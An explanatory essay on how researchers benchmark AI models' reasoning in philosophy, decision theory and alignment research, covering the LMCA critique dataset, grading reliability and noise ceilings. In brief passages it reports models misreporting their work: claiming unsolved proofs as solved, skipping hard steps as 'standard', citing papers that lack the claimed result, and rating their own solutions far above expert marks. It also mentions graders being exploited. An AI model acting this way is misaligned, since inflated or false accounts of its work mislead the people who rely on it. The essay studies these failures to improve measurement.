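# Measuring whether AI models reason well in philosophy and theoretical alignment: experiments and grading

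## What the tasks are and why researchers want to measure them

The evaluation of conceptual reasoning is a small and recent branch of AI evaluation. It deals with questions that have no agreed answer, such as those in philosophy, decision theory (the study of how to choose well under uncertainty) and AI safety strategy. Most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models, check a model's answers against a ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the graders' opinion, as in an algebra exam. Philosophy teachers have no such answer to check an ethics essay against, but a competent teacher can still give a high mark to an essay whose conclusion she rejects. The experiments in this field try to measure AI models with this kind of marking.

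### Five tasks

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) consider two replies. The first is that in trolley cases, most people's verdict on an act seems to depend on more than its consequences. The second is that utilitarianism runs into problems when the amounts of well-being are infinite. A reader can judge much about these replies without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. Both are sensible if Alice has ignored these problems, but the infinity objection becomes nearly irrelevant if she restricts her theory to finite cases. The trolley objection is more central but always rests on intuition, whereas a careful critic can make the infinity objection very hard to dispute.

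Another task is finding a counterexample to a definition. Philosophers long analysed knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published cases in 1963 that fit the definition but don't seem to be knowledge. In a well-known case of this kind, a woman reads three o'clock off a clock that stopped twelve hours ago. Her belief is true, and she has good reason to trust the clock, but she got the time right by luck. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats it as typical philosophical work to propose an analysis, test it on unusual cases, and then revise either the analysis or, sometimes, the intuition that conflicted with it.

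In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle of decision theory, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one. The open box holds $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a player who treats her own choice as evidence about the contents expects $990,000 from taking only the closed box and $11,000 from taking both. A player who reasons about causes notes that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed one holds. Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is over which should guide the choice. A physical experiment probably wouldn't settle it, and the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Can AI do philosophy?* that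 nobody needs one to find the right answer.

Judging research proposals is closer to everyday scientific work. A team may have two competent plans for detecting when a model deceives its users, but time for only one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) turns such choices into a benchmark. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals from one to five, and a model has to identify which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

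The remaining example is a theorem about an idealised agent, a simplified mathematical model of something that reasons or decides. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues formally defined what it means to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements one has not yet proved or refuted, and they proved that an algorithm meeting their definition exists. This is a task in theoretical alignment, which is work on making AI systems safe that relies more on argument, definition or proof than on experiments.

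### What makes a question conceptual

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if, roughly, nobody has realistic access to a ground-truth answer and there is no widely accepted method for resolving it. People can still make progress on such questions by considering and debating arguments.

Whether a question is conceptual doesn't depend on how hard it is. The Riemann hypothesis has been open since 1859, but it isn't a conceptual question, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it. Whether a certain compound causes cancer isn't a conceptual question either. The requirement that argument can make progress presumably excludes pure matters of taste, which also have no ground truth but leave little to debate.

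Many tasks mix conceptual and checkable parts, as in voting theory. Theorists write down axioms, which are conditions that a good voting rule should meet. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings can satisfy all of a short list of plausible axioms. Anyone with the training can check his proof, but no proof will settle the conceptual questions of which axiom to give up and whether any of them captures what people mean by a fair election.

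The tasks above also mix checkable and contested parts. We can check Garrabrant's proof, but not whether his standard describes good reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, we can work out what a given decision theory recommends, and only the choice between theories is contested. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses this split. The index, which combines three benchmarks into one score, includes 407 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can reason correctly about situations like Newcomb's. Another 130 questions ask for the model's own attitudes in decision theory and don't count towards the score. For test designers, this means that a model may get its marks from the checkable part of a mixed task and reveal little about the rest.

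### Producing, judging and choosing

An experiment may test whether a model can produce good arguments, recognise them in others' work, or tell what is worth working on. A model that is good at one of these may not be good at another. Bentham's Bulldog holds that recognising good philosophy is generally easier than doing it: many people can see that Derek Parfit's work in ethics is very good, but very few could have written it. This observation is about people and isn't based on measurement, but if models are similar, a high score for judging arguments is weaker evidence that a model can produce them than one might hope. In August 2026 the Conceptual Reasoning Index tested only the judging of arguments, using an expert-rated set called LMCA, though Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of argument-writing.

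The ability to choose what is worth working on is usually called research taste, but a test of research taste may not measure that choice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines the term as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but measures only the last two. Its tasks fix the problem in advance. The model describes experiments in words, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing time the model needs to match the best human expert. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Baig and colleagues tested the choice between proposals before anyone had run them. The best model in that test, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

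*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals that models wrote from a 2025 snapshot of the literature with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models adopted the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks have little in common beyond the word "taste". One difference that does look important is that Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback.

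### Why researchers want a measurement

Developers can train a model on a task most easily when a program can check the result and reward success. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turns this into a rule, on which a task becomes easier to train for in proportion to how easily someone can verify its solutions. The pattern in current systems roughly fits. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks where progress is cheap to verify, and perform significantly worse where the work calls for strategic judgment. (METR is an organisation that tests what AI agents can do.)

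There is a hint of the same thing within philosophy. In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared how well models rate critiques with and without "thinking", the extended step-by-step reasoning that developers train into newer models. On their error measure, where lower is better, random guessing scores 0.173. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, but both differences are too small to mean much. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit doesn't carry over. The models they tested are now a year old.

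How easy it is to get feedback on a task may also be too simple an explanation for how well AI models do it. The LessWrong post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* uses transcripts of METR's tests to try to explain why agents are so much stronger on some tasks than on others. It found little or no support for any of the hypotheses it tried. The author mostly blames the data and the method, but takes the result as some evidence that no simple, measurable property of tasks explains the pattern.

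Measuring this reasoning is somewhat urgent because of the plan to automate AI safety research. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI systems may soon speed up the development of more capable ones, and that safety work will fall behind if it still depends on a small number of slow humans. He therefore wants AI that can do alignment research (research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend) as well as the best human experts. Building such AI requires a way to tell good work from bad. Without one, a model may learn to exploit its graders' biases or to cheat, or it may produce work that nobody knows how to evaluate.

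How serious the problem is depends on the type of research, which Carlsmith classifies by how people can evaluate it. Empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science. One of his examples is the finding that language models become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, which other researchers can test with further experiments. Neither experiments nor mathematics can settle questions in conceptual alignment research at the time when someone has to evaluate it. This research includes criticising safety plans that nobody can yet test, formalising notions such as agency, and working out how an AI system might come to do harm. Carlsmith says people have to evaluate such work mainly by thinking and arguing about it, and the human record at that looks to him "pretty weak".

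The distinction concerns how ideas are evaluated rather than the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's work on relativity therefore falls outside conceptual research, even though it was a major conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions. An idea's classification can also change. Some ideas about deceptive AI systems began as pure argument and became testable once models grew capable enough. Philosophy is the extreme case, on Carlsmith's account, because an ethical theory can never be checked against the facts as a forecast about AI eventually can.

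A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that conceptual progress matters a great deal in normal science too. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different numbers, which someone then has to make sense of. This seems right, and it means that the boundary between conceptual research and normal science is a matter of degree. The objection does less to weaken the claim that evaluation gets harder as experiments play a smaller role, which is the claim that matters for automation.

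Empirical alignment research is already moving fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), all of which have public benchmarks. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had contributed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They also distinguish this work from alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, and suggest a division of labour in which humans choose or build the benchmarks. But deciding what should count as deception, and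 whether a benchmark measures it, is partly a conceptual question.

Cooper and colleagues give the reason for most of the experiments in this field. Whether people deal with AI risks in time may depend on how early AI can help with the hard-to-check work, relative to when it acquires dangerous abilities, and nobody can deliberately improve an ability without measuring it. Bad measurement is also dangerous, because automated research that only looks sound could mislead the people who rely on it.

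### Reliability, validity and agreement

A score is reliable to the degree that repeated or independent grading gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it measures the quality its designers care about. *TastyBench*, for example, ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, as a stand-in for how much the research helped its field. This measure is highly reliable because two people who count the same citations over the same period will get the same number. Its validity depends on whether fast-cited papers are the ones that showed good taste, which recounting citations can't establish.

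Reliability is harder to achieve with human graders, and researchers usually check it by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how closely independent graders' scores of the same item match. One example comes from ratings that Cooper and colleagues collected. A short text defends approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like, partly on the ground that it frees them from voting strategically. A critique replies that a voter who likes two candidates and hates a third still has to think strategically about whether to approve one or both. Emery Cooper and Lukas Finnveden each gave this critique 0.35 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1, but they scored its components differently. Cooper gave 0.50 for centrality (how much the issue matters to the text under attack) and 0.67 for strength (how well the attack succeeds), while Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products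 of their two scores are close, at 0.335 and 0.320, because they agreed about how much damage the critique does but divided it differently between centrality and strength. For this reason Cooper and colleagues advise using only the product.

An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows what the graders agreed on and how it was calculated. Baig and colleagues report two figures for the same benchmark. When they count only the pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement is 83%, but that covers 50 of the 92 pairs. To cover the rest, they let different researchers supply the two scores, and agreement is 77%. Some agreement also happens by chance. Guessing between two proposals would produce agreement half the time, and two graders who each dismiss 90% of critiques as weak, without reading any of them, will agree on 82% on average.

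Even real agreement between graders doesn't show that their grades are valid, because graders can share a bias. Two graders who both favour long, confident prose will agree with each other and reward the wrong thing. Cooper and colleagues point out a related risk in their own ratings. The long critiques they wrote for the dataset are almost always strong, and the critiques models wrote are disproportionately weak, so a model could score well by recognising whose style a critique is in, without following the argument.

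## How grading reasoning differs from grading answers

Shared bias and telltale style do little harm when a grader only compares an answer with a key, but they matter more as she relies more on her own judgment. A proof of a known theorem requires some judgment to grade, an argument for a disputed conclusion requires more, and a research direction that nobody has pursued yet requires the most.

### A final answer

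In Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's strongest high-school mathematicians, contestants raise every entry in row n of Pascal's triangle to the power k, add the results and divide by n + 1. They must find every k for which this gives a whole number for all positive n. The answer is all even k. A grader with the answer key needs no mathematics to mark this answer, and a program could mark it too.

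Suppose a student tries n = 2. The row is 1, 2, 1, so the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. This correctly rules out every odd k. She then tries k = 2 and k = 4 for a few more values of n, gets a whole number each time, and writes "all even k". Her answer is right, so a grader who checks only the answer would give her full marks, even though she guessed that even k always work, and proving that is the hard part.

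Grading against an answer key can also mark a model wrong when it has found the right answer. In a test by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025), QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy a problem's condition, but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for putting one answer in a box. QwQ got no points for its proof either. Matching the key is good evidence of good reasoning only where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

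### A proof with a known conclusion

A grader of proofs usually knows that the conclusion is true, but this doesn't help her tell a good proof from a bad one, because both reach the same conclusion. She has to follow the steps and know which of them are hard. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) tested AI systems on research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The referees kept finding solutions that worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest step as a "standard argument", or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A reader from outside the field could easily mistake such a solution for a careful one.

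In 2025 models scored far worse when experts graded their proofs than when their final answers were checked against a key. On contests such as the AIME, where every answer is a whole number, the leading models matched or beat top human participants. Petrov and colleagues had eleven models attempt each of the six USAMO problems four times, and two experts marked every solution out of seven points. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came first with an average of 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0, and the other seven models all scored below 5%. The grading of the four best models wasn't fully blind. Some of the models also came out after the problems were public, but seeing the problems beforehand could only have raised these low scores. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, with the notable exceptions of two attempts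 by o3.

These scores are now out of date. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USAMO. The problems were new and the grading was different (a jury of models marked the proofs, and people then reviewed all of them), but neither change seems likely to explain a jump from 30% to 98%.

The harder tests now use research problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions. ProofCouncil, a program that has several models work together on a problem, solved nine for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

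Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a problem counted as solved if its solution scored at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this threshold allows minor errors that are easy to fix. A blank scored zero, but a wrong proof could score below zero to account for the work of reading it. Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three problems and submitted nothing for five. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees also scored exposition and attribution separately, and they found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June, but the problems and the rubric had both changed since then.

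Even when everyone accepts the conclusion, grading is slow and graders disagree. For the June round, referees met for two days to do reviewing that normally takes half a year or more for a mathematical proof, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The line between minor and major flaws was unclear, so the best system's score was "six or seven". *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took the 39 solutions from that round, dropped one system's error-ridden work and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16, so the referees had disagreed about nearly half of the other systems' solutions.

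School olympiad problems come with a detailed marking scheme, which helps graders agree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO and had two experts mark them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%.

A marking scheme is written with particular solutions in mind, so it can penalize a sound solution that takes a different approach. In the June round, one system solved a problem about random processes by an approach unlike the human proof, and the referees were impressed. A grader who gave points only for the steps of the human proof would have failed that solution. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, therefore instructed its experts to judge whether the submitted proof was sound and to ignore how closely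 it resembled a reference. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes another remedy, sorting the known solutions by approach and writing a separate rubric for each. This is fairer to unusual solutions only if someone has already thought of them.

Graders can also miss errors that are beyond their own skill. Models were very poor graders in 2025. For example, o3-mini gave its own USAMO solutions 19.5 points, while experts gave them 0.9. Models have improved since, but none of the 20 that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a more worrying case from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. One model-based grader picked the proofs to submit, and a separate jury of models marked them afterwards. Their grades tracked each other closely, but both gave credit to proofs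 of Problems 3 and 6 that the official graders then gave only one point each. The agreement between the two gave no sign of the errors, which were found only by better graders.

### An argument with a contested conclusion

When the conclusion is disputed, the grader has to set aside her own opinion of it and still know a good deal about the debate. One position in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues is that selecting for a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique appeals to a person-affecting view, on which, roughly, an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. On this view the two cases differ, because deafening makes the newborn worse off, while the selected child would otherwise never have existed.

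The grader has to know that many people find the person-affecting view compelling, that it has counterintuitive consequences elsewhere, and how much of this the critique should have addressed, but she doesn't have to decide whether the view is true. The critique is fairly strong at face value, but a grader who counts the known objections to person-affecting views against it will give it a lower score. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance these two ways of rating and didn't always agree on how much weight to give each.

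A reference answer is even less useful here than in mathematics, where different proofs of a theorem at least reach the same conclusion. The trolley and infinity objections to utilitarianism can both be good, though they share no premise. A third objection is that nobody can add up well-being across different people. A grader whose key contained only one of these objections would mark the other two wrong. A longer key would help, but nobody can list every good objection in advance, and a researcher may be hoping for a new one.

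Grades also depend heavily on how the grader interprets the text, whereas in mathematics definitions fix most of what a statement means. Cooper and colleagues suspect that interpretation is the biggest source of disagreements that are hard to resolve. One of their position texts is a blog post by Caspar Oesterheld about beliefs concerning who or where one is. Some pragmatists say that such questions matter only insofar as they affect what one should do. On one reading, Oesterheld concludes that these beliefs are important even for people who sympathise with the pragmatists. On another, he also concludes that pragmatism is compelling, which makes a critique of the pragmatists' premise far more central. There was debate about which reading was right, even though Oesterheld was one of the raters.

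Critiques written by models are also hard to grade because, as Cooper and colleagues found, models sometimes make a correct point "by accident" and then show that they haven't understood it. A grader of mathematics can usually check whether the next step follows, but a grader of philosophy has to decide how much credit an undeveloped remark deserves, and a generous grader may read their own better argument into it.

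Philosophy also has no equivalent of the official olympiad graders. If every rater misses the same flaw in an argument, it may go unnoticed until a more able reader finds it, and the raters may then not accept that it is a flaw.

### A research direction

Someone grading a research direction has to estimate what it will lead to. When Bernhard Riemann lectured on the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, a competent listener could judge the mathematics, but nobody could have known that Einstein would build general relativity on it about sixty years later.

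Waiting for the outcome solves only part of the problem. The result of a single project is weak evidence about the judgment behind it, because a sensible choice can fail and a foolish one can succeed. Researchers also rarely learn what the projects they turned down would have found. Test designers therefore use a stand-in for the outcome, such as the preferences Baig and colleagues collected from researchers or the citation counts in *TastyBench*.

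Mathematicians have this problem too. Abouzaid and colleagues regard finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks as at least as important as proving theorems. But they have no concrete proposal for an experiment that would measure how well AI systems find them, so they test only proofs.

### The noise ceiling

Human ratings contain errors, so even a perfect judge scored against them would fall short of full marks. The highest score such a judge could expect is called the noise ceiling. LMCA is the set of expert-rated arguments in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's score on LMCA is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings fall exactly on an upward-sloping straight line when plotted against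 each other, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Write X for the experts' rating of an argument, T for the argument's true quality and E for the error, so that X = T + E. Assume that the errors are unrelated to true quality. The variance of the ratings, which measures how spread out they are, is then Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability r is the share of this spread that comes from real differences in quality:

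r = Var(T) / Var(X)

A perfect judge reports T. Since the errors are unrelated to T, the covariance between her ratings and the experts' is just Var(T). To get the correlation, divide by both standard deviations:

corr(T, X) = Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(X)) = √(Var(T) / Var(X)) = √r

Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between their raters that a maximally good model would score roughly 85 on LMCA. If √r is 0.85, then r is about 0.72.

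Nobody can observe T, but r can be estimated by having a second expert rate the same arguments. If the second expert's errors are the same size as the first's and independent of them, the covariance between the two experts' ratings is again Var(T), so the ratings correlate at exactly r. If two experts correlate at 0.72, a perfect judge would correlate at 0.85 with either of them. A model can therefore agree with an expert as well as another expert does and still have room to improve.

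Averaging several ratings of the same argument raises the ceiling, because independent errors partly cancel. With k ratings, reliability rises from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). LMCA has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, so more than half of them have only one rating. The 0.72 figure therefore combines arguments rated once with arguments rated several times.

The same arithmetic applies when the noise is in the grader. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, one grading run by a Nemotron model correlated at 0.563 with human marks on 90 proofs, and the average of five runs correlated at 0.726. We would expect this rise if any two runs correlate at about 0.5. In that case, averaging more runs would never raise the correlation past a limit just under 0.80, because averaging can't remove mistakes that the model makes every time. The reported correlation passed 0.8 only with a different model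 as a second judge.

The assumption that raters err independently is probably the weakest part of the derivation. Suppose true quality accounts for 60% of the spread in ratings, a taste that all the experts share for 12%, and individual error for the remaining 28%. The experts then correlate at 0.72, and the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.85. A judge who responds only to true quality would reach √0.60, or about 0.77, and would need to share the experts' taste to reach 0.85. The derivation also assumes that every argument has one true quality. If a text has two reasonable readings, as Oesterheld's post seems to, the formula treats the difference between them as error.

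The other two benchmarks in the index don't depend on human ratings in this way. The multiple-choice questions on decision theory have an answer key, and ACCoRD measures whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are logically consistent. Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling at about 100 for both. LMCA has a weight of 60% and the other two have 20% each, so the ceiling of the whole index is

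0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 51 + 20 + 20 = 91

Most of the uncertainty in the index's maximum comes from the estimate for LMCA. If LMCA's true ceiling were 80, the index's maximum would be 88, and if it were 90, the maximum would be 94. ACCoRD's ceiling of 100 is for consistency only, so a model could reach it while being consistently wrong.

### What easy items do to a score

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly and another answers 70. If we add 900 easy, correctly labeled questions and both models get all of them right, the scores become 960 and 970 out of 1,000. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one, but the better model is still ahead by ten questions, and the new questions add no noise.

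Cooper and colleagues point out that, with graded ratings, adding critiques that are easy to recognise as weak can make a score less informative. Imagine a position text with one excellent critique, which the expert rates 0.95, and some bad ones, which she rates 0.05. Model A rates the excellent critique 0.95 and the bad ones 0.10. Model B rates the excellent critique 0.05 and the bad ones 0.06. With a single bad critique, A's average error is 0.025 and B's is 0.455. With 99 bad critiques, A's average error is about 0.050 and B's is about 0.019. B has the lower average error once there are at least 23 bad critiques, even though it missed the only good one, because the score then mostly measures whether a model rates bad critiques 0.06 or 0.10. That difference means very little, and the expert herself might not reproduce it on another day.

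A correlation, such as LMCA's score in the index, is unaffected by a constant offset like A's and would rank A first. But easy items can distort a correlation too. If a set contains many hopeless critiques and many decent ones, a model that can separate the two groups will score well even if it can't tell which of the decent critiques is best.

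## The case for rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues observe that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion often agree about the arguments. For example, a utilitarian and her critic may both think that an objection is strong, that it is irrelevant, or that it attacks a claim the theory doesn't need. If so, experts can provide a standard for judging arguments even where nobody can provide one for conclusions. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) is based on this idea.

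### Why arguments may be easier to judge

Suppose Alice is 90% confident that utilitarianism is true and Bob is only 10% confident. Both read a new objection and think it should halve the odds. Alice's odds fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which leaves her about 82% confident. Bob's fall from 1:9 to 1:18, which leaves him at about 5%. They still disagree about utilitarianism almost as much as before, but they agree exactly about how strong the objection is. Judging the theory requires them to weigh everything they believe about ethics, while judging the objection requires only a small part of that.

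Cooper and colleagues concede that the claim is hard to justify in theory, so they point to how philosophy works in practice. Few of its big debates have ended, but both sides usually accept that many of the same arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is decent evidence that philosophers agree on which arguments deserve attention, but weaker evidence that they agree on how good those arguments are, since textbooks also teach arguments that most philosophers reject, such as Anselm's proof that God exists. The team's own ratings support the claim more directly. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

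Raters should agree most easily when the context is fixed, because the force of a reply depends on the text it answers. For example, a text might defend a policy because it has a certain advantage, and a critique might reply only that the policy could have downsides, without naming any. The reply has almost no force, because anyone who would write the text already knows that policies have downsides. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in". But if the text claims that we should adopt every policy with that advantage, the same reply has some force, since the writer seems to have forgotten that the downsides could outweigh the advantage.

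Sometimes experts can't rate an argument without judging the contested conclusion. A position may rest entirely on the claim that God exists, or that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique may simply deny that claim. An expert then has to take a side to rate the critique's strength. The same can happen with a thought experiment that appeals to intuition, because people's intuitions often match their conclusions. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but they grant that other raters might have produced a different result. Four of their six raters also wrote the paper, so the group may well have been more like-minded than philosophers in general.

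The approach also assumes that good judgments about arguments help people reach good conclusions. This assumption is supported by the fact that people normally reach philosophical conclusions by constructing and considering arguments. Cooper and colleagues connect their work to AI debate, a proposal to have models argue against each other to help a human judge better. Researchers can test whether a debate leads the judge to the right answer when that answer is known, but they can't do this in philosophy.

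Much of AI safety may have to rely on argument. In a forum post announcing the Conceptual Reasoning Index, Cooper points out that much of this work concerns AI systems more capable than any human, for which there is no obvious comparison, and that people might have to get some things right the first time. That is a good reason to want models that judge arguments well. But LMCA tests them on one critique at a time, and someone could rate twenty objections to utilitarianism correctly without knowing whether all twenty together refute the theory.

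### Building the dataset

LMCA has grown since the first paper, and its versions are easy to confuse. The September 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 position texts, with 1,458 ratings. A release called *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* had over 1,000 rated critiques, and the team was willing to share about 500 of them. They called this release "half-baked", partly because only a small minority of the items dealt with AI safety or decision theory. Cooper and colleagues report that the version in the August 2026 index has 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. The dataset isn't public, but researchers can request access.

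According to the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues built the dataset by first collecting position texts, which range from a single line to an essay of many pages. They adapted 168 from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote most of the text of another 68. Most of the rest were volunteers' philosophy coursework (41), handwritten texts (27) or texts from other datasets (28), including transcripts of competitive debates.

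Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To get these, the team had models produce a large number of critiques, had its best model graders rate them all, and favoured the ones on which the graders disagreed most. When two graders disagree sharply, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is an easy way to find critiques that are hard to judge. The team also added some critiques that the graders had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. The set may contain unusually many critiques that those particular graders misjudge, which would put the same models at a disadvantage when the benchmark compares them with others.

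Experts then rated each critique without seeing who or what had written it. The blinding was imperfect, because the source was visible for some early ratings and raters can often tell when a model wrote a critique. Rating took about 5 to 15 minutes for a short text and critique, and over half an hour for some longer ones. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version. Other experts rated a minority of the critiques as a check, so a model's score largely measures how closely it matches one person's judgment.

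When experts differed widely on a critique, they discussed it and could add a revised rating, but the original stayed on record. Emery Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest model graders. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but it can't catch errors she shares with the models, because those produce no disagreement.

### What the seven ratings mean

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including centrality and strength. Centrality is how much it would damage the position if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how well the critique refutes those claims.

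The rubric includes a small example with probabilities. A text argues that Z is true if either X or Y is true, and that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely. Z is then 75% likely. If X turns out to be false, Z falls to 50%, which is a third lower, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. Suppose that the critique doesn't refute X but makes it half as likely, which is a strength of 0.5. X is now 25% likely, and the probability of Z is

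1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

This is a sixth lower than 75%, and a sixth is 1/3 × 1/2. The product of centrality and strength is therefore the share of their confidence in the position that a reader should lose, if they found it convincing before reading the critique.

Centrality and strength are much less clear when taken separately, as the earlier ratings of a critique of approval voting showed. Suppose another critic objects that approval voting fails a test every voting system supposedly has to pass, when in fact the test hardly matters. If the target is approval voting as a whole, the critique is central but weak, with a centrality of perhaps 1 and a strength of perhaps 0.1. If the target is the claim that approval voting passes the test, the critique is peripheral but strong, and the two scores are swapped. Both readings give a product of 0.1, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the combined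 score.

Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, with more weight on the claims that matter most to it. It is deliberately separate from strength. A critique that makes one good point and nine bad ones usually gets the same product of centrality and strength as the good point would alone, but the bad points lower its correctness score. A trivial complaint can be entirely correct without weakening the argument it criticizes.

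Clarity measures whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what the critique means, so a dense but rigorous proof can get full marks. Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing, such as a complaint that the author ignores unspecified "nuanced complexities". A bad argument doesn't count, because it is at least an attempt to contribute. The "single issue" rating is 1 if the critique makes one point and 0 if it makes several independent ones, and it isn't meant to measure quality.

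Raters set the last dimension, the overall score, by starting from the product of centrality and strength and then adjusting for everything else. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation in a confused text full of errors might get only 0.5.

Some of the rules are conventions that another team could reasonably have set differently. For instance, appeals to authority don't count toward a critique's strength, so a critique of dualism gets no credit for pointing out that most philosophers reject it. But the opinion of people who have studied a question for years is surely some evidence, and a model that gives it a little weight isn't necessarily reasoning badly. One of the 2025 paper's two model rankings used a basic prompt that included only the instructions for the overall score and so left out this rule.

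### An example with Aunt Dahlia

A principle usually traced to David Hume is that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. One position text contains a purported counterexample. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the text, both premises are factual because the first only describes what a person believes and the second only describes whether her beliefs are true.

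Critique 1 accepts that the argument is valid but wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it. Critique 3 places the "ought" in the second premise instead. For the argument to work, that premise must imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it, which is a moral claim.

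Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Nguyen rated both critiques, and their scores are listed below in that order. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the first critique.

| | Critique 1, experts | Critique 1, Claude Opus 4 | Critique 3, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
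| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
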